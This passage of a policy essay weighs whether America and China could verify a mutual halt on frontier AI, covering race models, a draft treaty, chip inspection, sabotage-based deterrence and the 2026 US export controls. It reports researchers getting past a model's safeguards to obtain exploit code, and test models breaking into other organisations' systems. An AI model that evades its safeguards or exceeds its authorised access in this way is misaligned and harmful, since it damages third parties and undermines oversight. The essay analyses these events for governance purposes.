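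The country that is behind is also harder to persuade to pause. If one country is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The threshold for its rival is 2.8 times. On this model, China, as the follower, would need to fear losing control more than America would before agreeing to pause.

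In the model behind these thresholds, one country still goes on to win safely after both pause, so a "pause" is closer to very careful development than to a real halt. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single actor that chooses once, and assume that both judge the danger in the same way. They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked.

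Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated effort, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. They find that countries will probably accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are greater. The model is even less suited to studying a halt because one country always builds AGI, so it can show how countries might race more carefully but not how they might stop. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adds existential risks that accumulate on the way to AGI, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

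### What each side can see of the other

Advocates of a halt usually want more transparency, but an early model of AI races suggests that some kinds could make a disaster more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution. The team with the highest score, capability minus caution, wins. A disaster is more likely if the winner has been less careful.

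The model also has a measure of enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity, and with capability varying as widely as caution, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable anyone is and 67% if everybody knows. Halving the enmity reduces those figures to zero and 42%. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that can see a close rival behind it has a reason to cut corners.

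Inspections that revealed how close the race was, without leading to a halt, might therefore encourage both sides to go faster. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams can't stop and can only choose how carefully to race. Enmity also cannot exceed 1, so no team ever thinks losing is worse than disaster, though some security officials might.

Transparency looks more useful once stopping is possible. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop for good, and whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going further, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and follow.

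Delays in detecting a halt make this harder. The company that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger keeps growing in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection generally helps, but it also reduces what each company loses by waiting for the other to stop first. In a version where each company suspects that its rival might never stop, enough suspicion leads both to race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop.

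There is some experimental evidence that the fear of falling behind affects people in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more at first. Unsafe choices built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' early moves, their opponents' moves and the fear of falling behind all helped explain their choices, as did their attitudes to risk.

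The risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, as in an earlier model of AI races, *To regulate or not* (2019). A loss of control over AI could harm both countries, whichever one caused it. So the experiment is better evidence about the fear of falling behind than about whether a shared danger would lead people to stop together.

A halt between governments would probably be reversible, so a second model by the same economists is more relevant. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let companies pause and restart while safety research catches up. Companies race when the risk is low and slow down together when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, although the companies in their model can lose only profits, whereas a country might fear domination by its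 rival.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain in this model. If a company can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Similarly, if a government learned of a secret Chinese training run only when the finished AI system appeared, China could build a larger lead before that government responded.

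## What it would take to make a halt bind China

On the illustrative scores used earlier, America should join a halt only if there is a better than 60% chance that it really binds China. Beijing's signature alone wouldn't make that likely enough. American officials would also need to know where China's AI chips are, what they are computing and whether any more are hidden, and to have a response ready for a breach. Chinese officials would want the same assurance about America.

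MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted an unusually detailed treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The team describes the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

### What the treaty would forbid

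Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the size of training runs instead. It measures size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer hands over code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
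| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, including China's DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴. Under the halt, companies could keep running these models but could not retrain them heavily or build larger successors.

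The ceiling is this low partly to allow for improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years could match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning, so a government checking its rival's compliance would have to monitor researchers as well as machines.

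### Locating the chips

A few months before the draft treaty, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed 35 measures that a halt might use and rated how ready each one was in July 2025. Fifteen faced no technological hurdle, twelve needed significant work, and eight lacked even a working prototype or had important details still undefined. The main ones for checking on a rival were:

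| Step | Ready | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Tracking shipments, periodic inspections | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Monitor data centres | Resident inspectors, cameras, limits on the links between chips | Deciding which sites need monitoring | AI systems that act as auditors |
| Tell forbidden training from permitted use | Compute thresholds | Capability thresholds, chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls built into chips, monitoring software that resists tampering |
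| Detect hidden work | Espionage, whistleblowers, tracking key researchers | Surveillance of AI research | Monitoring of consumer chips |

These ratings cover only technology. Espionage is rated as ready because governments already do it, but an official can infer little from that rating about whether American spies would find a particular Chinese site.

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but operators of small clusters might have to move them into a larger, monitored building and use them remotely.

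Governments would start with the largest clusters, because these are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. At the efficiency the team assumes, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so

time to reach the ceiling = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵) seconds.

| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach the ceiling | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
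| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the target date is about when a run begun on the first day would reach the ceiling. Nobody has tried to meet such a schedule. It also allows two years to find the smallest clusters, which fits awkwardly with the treaty text's 120-day deadline for countries to register every covered cluster.

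Sales records would make AI chips much easier to find, because few companies make or sell them. The records would help less in China, where smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s, according to Scher and colleagues. Chinese authorities might struggle to trace these chips even if they wanted to, and American officials could easily mistake the missing chips for a sign of a secret programme.

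### Telling forbidden training from permitted use

A data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in an afternoon, so an annual visit would be useless. The treaty would instead require continuous monitoring of large sites by resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check the declarations.

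The simplest check is for inspectors to replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas running a finished model (inference) requires much less communication. With slow cables, the chips could still run models for customers but would be very poor at training. This needs no new chip technology, but it depends on the training methods of 2025. A method that worked over slow connections would defeat it, which is one reason the draft restricts research into such methods.

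Chips with built-in controls could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand covert tampering by a capable government, and that less secure versions could be ready in months. Until the technology is good enough, any chips that inspectors can't check would have to be switched off.

Checking how companies use permitted models could be harder than detecting forbidden training. The draft lets companies run existing models because, in August 2025, it wasn't clear that these could speed up AI research by much. By July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* thought this could soon change. If a model can do AI research, inspectors would need to know whether thousands of copies are writing accounting software or designing a better training algorithm, and slow cables wouldn't help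 them find out. The MIRI team accepts that checking inference might become impossible as models improve, so the plan probably gets weaker the longer governments wait to adopt it.

### Finding hidden sites

China could obey every rule at its declared data centres and train a model somewhere else. A larger project would be harder to hide. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the power lines and waste heat. Intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, according to Scher and colleagues, who are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A large site could still pass for another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors might have to visit those too.

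Small hidden sites pose a limited threat. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in 12 days, but would need more than three years for a training run 100 times the ceiling. With 10,000 chips, that larger run would take about four months. America could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the smallest sites, as long as the research restrictions held and Chinese scientists weren't steadily reducing the compute they needed.

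Those restrictions are harder to check than a building. The team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside sensitive organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad with their families. A large secret project would be hard to hide because many people would have to keep quiet, but a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might still find a better algorithm unnoticed.

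A country that suspected a site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China. China could therefore block an inspection of its own site, so the United States would have no guaranteed right of access. Washington could still learn something from a refusal, and the draft lets both countries continue their own intelligence gathering and forbids them to obstruct each other's satellites.

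### Responding to a breach

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, which is fast for diplomacy. But in five days, an undeclared site with 100,000 chips could do more than 40 times the computation permitted for a single run.

Penalties would begin with closer monitoring, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. In an emergency, a country could take them without prior permission. Other members would agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards. Since the Council acts by consensus, America or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

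Either country could also leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large clusters or hand them over. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons anyway, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres. These switches would make a Chinese exit much less dangerous to America, but few people at the Pentagon are likely to want China to have that power over American data centres.

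### Countries outside the agreement

A halt that bound only America and China could still fail if a third country kept developing AI. The MIRI team thinks the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. Yet MIRI argues that a coalition would not need every country to join, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need.

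The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. Those countries' existing chips would wear out, and inspectors would notice if they rented computing power inside the coalition for forbidden work. Countries that joined would get access to supervised compute, while those that stayed out would face trade restrictions. Members would also forbid their citizens to help banned projects abroad, because even a few experienced researchers who moved could greatly help a small programme.

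This argument is reasonable for countries with few chips of their own, but it doesn't show that a coalition could do without China, which MIRI counts among the founding members. China already has substantial compute and its own chipmakers. Export controls can slow its progress, but they can't keep it below a compute limit that a thousand H100s could exceed in 12 days.

Taiwan is a further difficulty. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Beijing would have a veto over decisions by the body monitoring Taiwan's chip factories, and some American officials would object to that even if they thought the rest of the treaty was sound.

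### What inspectors would learn

Inspection can also make the inspected country less safe, a problem the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examine in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A country will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same, but inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal where the rival's forces are and how to defeat them. A deal is possible only if both sides can safely allow enough inspection to catch cheating. Otherwise both keep arming, even though an agreement would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in cases as different as Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and the superpowers during the Cold War.

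MIRI's draft has this problem in several places. Developers of medium-sized models would have to show inspectors all of their code and training data. Inspectors couldn't copy the data or carry storage devices away, but they could remember what they read. The central body would have to protect trade and state secrets, yet it would also have to pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. America probably has more to lose because its companies are ahead. A Chinese inspector who learned how they train their models might shorten the lead the halt was supposed to preserve.

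The chip register would also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a country whose chips sit in a few known places is easier to stop if it breaks out of the treaty. A military planner could see it as a reason not to sign. The largest data centres are already visible from space, so the register would mainly expose smaller sites and military and intelligence sites. The draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but these are also where the other side would most expect to find cheating.

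Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict by designing checks that reveal only whether a site is complying. Some simple versions are possible now:

- Inspectors can look for fast networking equipment without seeing any code. The equipment is either there or it isn't.
- They can measure power, heat and network traffic from the edge of a site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors weighed and scanned vehicles leaving certain factories without going inside.
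- They can confirm that a chip factory has shut down from satellite images and its electricity use. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips that rivals could check in this way, although it would leave existing chips running.

These checks protect secrets because they are crude. They work for a rule such as "no large training runs at all", but work poorly for a rule that permits some research and forbids the rest. A finer check that kept the details private would need secure chips or trustworthy AI auditors, and neither existed as a working prototype in mid-2025. So for now, governments seem able to avoid the trade-off between transparency and security in AI only by accepting a blunt halt. A blunt halt costs the economy more, which would give an already doubtful official another reason to refuse.

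### A rough deal first, better verification later

Most of MIRI's plan takes time. It moves from joint declarations and hotlines to confidential exchanges about data centres, then to tested inspections and finally a treaty. The 2026 essay *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* argued that a president who suddenly took superintelligence seriously would not have that time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and entered into force two years later. The essay predicts something closer to the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, with a few advisers making hurried decisions on incomplete information.

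The proposal begins with two to four weeks of emergency planning. The leading American companies would sign a voluntary charter setting out what they wouldn't do and how they would check on one another. Washington would then make an interim deal with Beijing to gain about three months. The deal would be meant to stop both countries just before recursive self-improvement, or fully automated AI R&D. Probably only a few data centres could support such a project, so spies, satellites and inspectors would concentrate on those. Meanwhile the American government would spend heavily on verification research, as it did on Covid vaccines, so that a more durable deal could follow.

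Security agencies already know and trust these methods, which is a big advantage in a crisis. A short deal also limits the damage if China cheats. If America started with a six-month lead and China kept working at full pace through a three-month deal, America would still be about three months ahead at the end. The author thinks America would lose less of its lead than that, because China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where America had stopped. America could therefore sign with less confidence that China would comply, but it would also gain less, since three months is not long to make AI safe.

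The paper suggests that America could use its lead to take some first steps alone, but shouldn't go far without China. An official worried about a unilateral pause would want to know exactly how far America should go alone.

The essay argues that elaborate hardware and cryptographic checks can wait, because fewer than 100 people work seriously on verification today and a crisis could multiply that number by a hundred or more. Barnett and colleagues on MIRI's technical team disagree. They want the hardware developed before anyone needs it, and chip tracking to start soon. The timescales favour them on the hardware. Even a very well funded programme would struggle to fit two to five years of development into three months, so governments would probably have to renew the rough deal several times while relying on the same spies and inspectors. But the essay has a good point about the order of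 work, because a president in a crisis could immediately use a tested inspection routine and an accurate list of data centres, but not half-finished secure chips.

They also disagree about when to stop. A deal that halts development just before recursive self-improvement preserves more of AI's benefits, but it requires someone to recognise that point. Scher and colleagues think nobody can do this reliably, so they would set a conservative limit early. If they are right, the interim deal could arrive too late. But if someone can reliably recognise the point, their treaty would needlessly give up years of useful progress.

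### Stopping a rival without its consent

All of these plans need Beijing to agree. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on the threat of sabotage instead. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence. A rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other countries would therefore sabotage the project first, and each country, expecting this, would hold back. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

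A government might begin its sabotage with cyberattacks, then corrupt the rival's models, and in an extreme case destroy data centres or cut off the supply of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives several precedents, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. It adds that deterrence would be stable only if each country could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

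MAIM suits people who think in terms of national security better than a treaty does. It doesn't depend on China's good faith or need the central international authority that Michael Kratsios objects to, and the agencies that would carry it out already spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their computer systems. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends MAIM, argues that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. A threat of sabotage provides a way to stop violations.

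But MAIM restrains America too. If Washington made its own bid for superintelligence, Beijing would have the same reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an American crash programme would typically end in extreme escalation, and advises countries not to protect their AI projects so heavily that a rival takes it as a sign of aggression. An official who wants America to win the race would have to leave American data centres open to Chinese attack, which may be harder to accept than letting in Chinese inspectors.

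### Whether sabotage would work

For MAIM to work, each country must notice in time that its rival is getting close to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest signs to watch, but a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress could also be too fast for spies to follow, or spread across too many laboratories. America might miss a real project, which could give China an overwhelming lead, or it might attack after mistaking an ordinary cloud-computing scheme for a superintelligence project. Knowing this, each country might decide to strike first.

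Arnold also points out that spies who learn how close a rival is may learn how to catch up with it. Coe and Vaynman's problem arises here too, but without a treaty to limit what the spies can take. He thinks spying is easier for China because American laboratories are poorly protected and Chinese ones are much harder to penetrate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They are right that a race without agreed limits would carry the same risk of a mistaken attack. Their reply is weaker against a halt with inspectors inside the data centres, because inspectors would normally see more than spies outside. But they don't reject inspections. They think deterrence would persuade governments to accept verification, since states will not rush to open their data centres without a strong reason.

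Other critics concentrate on escalation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat "unilateral and coercive", as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, and warn of attacks based on bad intelligence. They also doubt that the threat would deter a determined rival, since a country loses its project whether it gives it up or someone sabotages it, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the rival would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions. This may be true, but only a larger attack can stop a state that has revealed hostile intentions and protected its data centres.

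*Against racing to AGI* adds that a threat would make leaders slow down rather than retaliate only if those on both sides already believed in MAIM, and someone important might not know about it. It also expects the arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make projects harder to find and disrupt. But it accepts that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

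The remaining dispute is over what would justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, the use of a nuclear weapon. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford sees no equally clear line in AI development. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that once AI systems were improving themselves, superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put that gap at months or years. They propose fully autonomous AI research as the red line and argue that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. America has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

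AI research, however, could become autonomous gradually, inside a company that already uses AI for much of its work, which would be harder to notice than a power cut. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the same requirement, a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before it is too late. American companies are ahead, so they would probably reach any such level first, and under MAIM American data centres would then be the first at risk of sabotage.

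## What readiness costs before any halt, and what advocates offer in return

Readiness has drawbacks from the day a country starts preparing, whereas Chinese inspectors or saboteurs would be a problem for American data centres only once a treaty or a policy of deterrence was in force. America might accept those drawbacks and never get anything in return. An official who would gladly join a mutual halt could still think that preparing for one would put America at a disadvantage.

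Critics argue that the government could use a legal power to stop American companies while China carried on, and that having the power might create pressure to use it. Investors might also put their money elsewhere. Beijing might ask for something in return for taking part, such as looser chip controls, or use the talks to catch up. There is already some evidence on the American side, because in June 2026 Washington stopped two models without any law made for the purpose.

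### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in America and those employed by Anthropic, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

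The directive didn't tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that the capabilities Amazon described were by all accounts not cutting-edge.

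On 26 June Commerce eased the controls, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research.

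### Whether officials will stop a model for security reasons

These officials plainly would. The administration had publicly resisted anything like an "FDA for AI", yet it took one of America's most powerful models off the market for almost three weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that it intervened again that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach is untenable.

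Officials also restricted or delayed access to an OpenAI model, so the June order against Anthropic was probably not only punishment in the government's existing feud with the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness.

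But Anthropic could keep training successors throughout. The order was aimed at foreigners, which fits the goal of keeping America ahead, and it ended once the company had fixed the fault to the government's satisfaction. Lutnick presented the release of Fable 5 as a way to "strengthen America’s leadership in AI". The episode is therefore good evidence that officials will accept a short interruption over a specific fault that a company can repair, but weak evidence that they would accept a long halt imposed because nobody knew how to make the next model safe.

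The order also did little about China. Moonshot's model, which could write the same exploit code, was still available.

### A power to stop American companies

An official may fear that readiness would hand some future president a way to stop American laboratories while Chinese ones carried on. June showed that presidents can already do something close to this. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describe several other routes:

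- By declaring a national emergency, the president can activate more than 130 powers in existing statutes.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate international transactions, but only if the emergency comes at least substantially from abroad.
- The Defense Production Act gives the president broad power over domestic industry, although its key authorities had expired when CNAS was writing.

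Without a purpose-built power, the government would therefore realistically improvise one. Representative Ted Lieu makes this case for his AI Kill Switch Act. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argued from these incidents that the government needs a kill switch before a disaster. He answered the objection that the government already has the tools by pointing to its use in June of a "blunt trade instrument", which had no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Under his bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would restrict a dangerous system first and order a shutdown only as a last resort.

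Anthropic, the company affected in June, also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's power over aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block a release over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism.

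Limits like these make misuse less likely, but they don't make the power conditional on what China does. Coverage under the Kill Switch Act depends on training costs and revenue. Leaving China out seems right for emergencies, because if an American system were attacking hospitals, the US government would want it off whatever China was doing. But Congress could attach a condition to a general power to halt frontier development. For example, an order might lapse after 60 days unless the president certified that China was complying with a matching halt.

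The Kill Switch Act would barely slow American laboratories. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that it covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The OpenAI breach that came to light two days before Lieu introduced the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would also miss a company that used an unreleased model to automate its own research, which worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Officials therefore have little reason to fear the bill, but it also gives advocates very little of what a mutual halt would need.

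### Pressure to use the power

Some of the bill's supporters see it as a first step. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned, called it "a great step in the right direction" in the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In the same release, Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, said AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". An official cannot know which of them a future president would listen to after a frightening incident.

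Advocates of preparation reply that the pressure to act comes from the incident itself, and that a government without good options will choose bad ones. Egan and colleagues recall that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear energy back for decades. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster innovation, sees a similar reaction starting against AI. In its August 2026 report on pacing, IFP notes that fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centres and that New York had paused permits for the largest ones. A ban on data centres would slow AI research but also block the use of AI to solve other problems.

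The events of June partly support both sides. The government stopped the models without a switch designed for the purpose, so withholding the power offers little protection. But officials acted on weak grounds. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier companies. Milder options would make each intervention less damaging, which might tempt officials to intervene more often.

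Much therefore depends on what triggers a halt. A vague trigger, such as "unacceptable risk", would leave a president exposed to shifting public demands, while a measurable threshold would at least give the president a reason to refuse them.

### Investment

Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just before the June order, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. Kahn wrote within hours of the shutdown that the decision could make investors less enthusiastic. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected them to question whether American AI companies were a safe investment. He also thought many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home, which would directly benefit China.

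These were predictions about a sudden order with no published reasons. A known rule might have a different effect. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that industry depends on clear, consistent rules. He thought the Biden administration's proposals were flawed but predictable. If he is right, investors could prefer a narrow statute to the present arrangement, in which a company may suddenly lose its main product.

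Lieu makes a more ambitious claim, that brakes "are what let cars go fast". This is reasonable for individual products, since a bank may be readier to buy an AI agent that someone can reliably switch off. The argument is weaker for a halt, because an investor in a data centre built to train the next model wants to know whether the government could forbid that training for years, and reliable off switches on today's products don't remove that uncertainty.

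Axios notes that a complicated certification process would be much harder for start-ups than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through it. Michael Kratsios's complaint that safety rules entrench incumbents applies here whatever China does.

### Preparation that needs nothing from China

Some readiness work would be useful even to an official who never expects a halt. Egan and colleagues at CNAS present risk management as "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", and most of what they recommend is ordinary emergency planning.

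They want federal agencies to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and to distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures that spread to critical infrastructure. Agencies would then update the playbooks they use for cyber emergencies and rehearse with the companies. The government's cybersecurity agency ran two such exercises in 2024, and Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first. CNAS also proposes an AI Security Review Board to investigate serious incidents, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. An earlier board for cyber incidents had neither, and it completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

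A record of incidents would also help with the argument about halting. The chance that a danger sign ever comes, d, was one of the least certain numbers in the earlier model. Careful investigation of near misses would give officials better grounds for raising or lowering that number, and a better idea of what a sensible trigger for a halt might be.

CNAS suggests talking to China about incident response, through meetings of officials, academics and people from industry. It cites as a precedent a convention on helping other countries after a nuclear accident, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed after Chernobyl. Such talks would not require either country to slow down.

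### The Institute for Progress's version of pacing

IFP's report is the most detailed attempt so far to make pacing acceptable to people who want America to stay ahead. IFP first tests the claims in the employees' statement, and finds real support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling roughly every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August 2026. IFP thinks the arguments that automation is dangerous and that pacing would help are more qualitative.

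The report then defines pacing as an if-then rule:

1. The government and companies specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them in advance.
2. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research.
3. The company puts them to work serving customers and building new applications, or making AI and society safer.

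Illustrative thresholds include an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or one that helps someone make an effective biological weapon on a small budget. Progress could continue under this rule, possibly much faster than today. IFP mainly wants to avoid a world in which capabilities jump every day or week, leaving nobody time to prepare defences.

This makes the plan easier on investors than a halt, because data centres could keep earning money. It would still be a large change. IFP says leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers, so a threshold could affect the larger share of their computing.

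The "if" in IFP's rule is about danger, not about China. IFP recognises the problem this creates. Washington could probably enforce limits at home with existing legal tools, but doing so alone might put American companies at a disadvantage. It therefore doesn't ask anyone to start pacing now. It proposes only preparatory measures, and gives five criteria for them. They should:

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
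- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The criteria closely match the objections to readiness. The third is meant to limit the burden of staying ready, and the fourth would matter most to an official worried about losing ground.

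### What pays off if no halt ever comes

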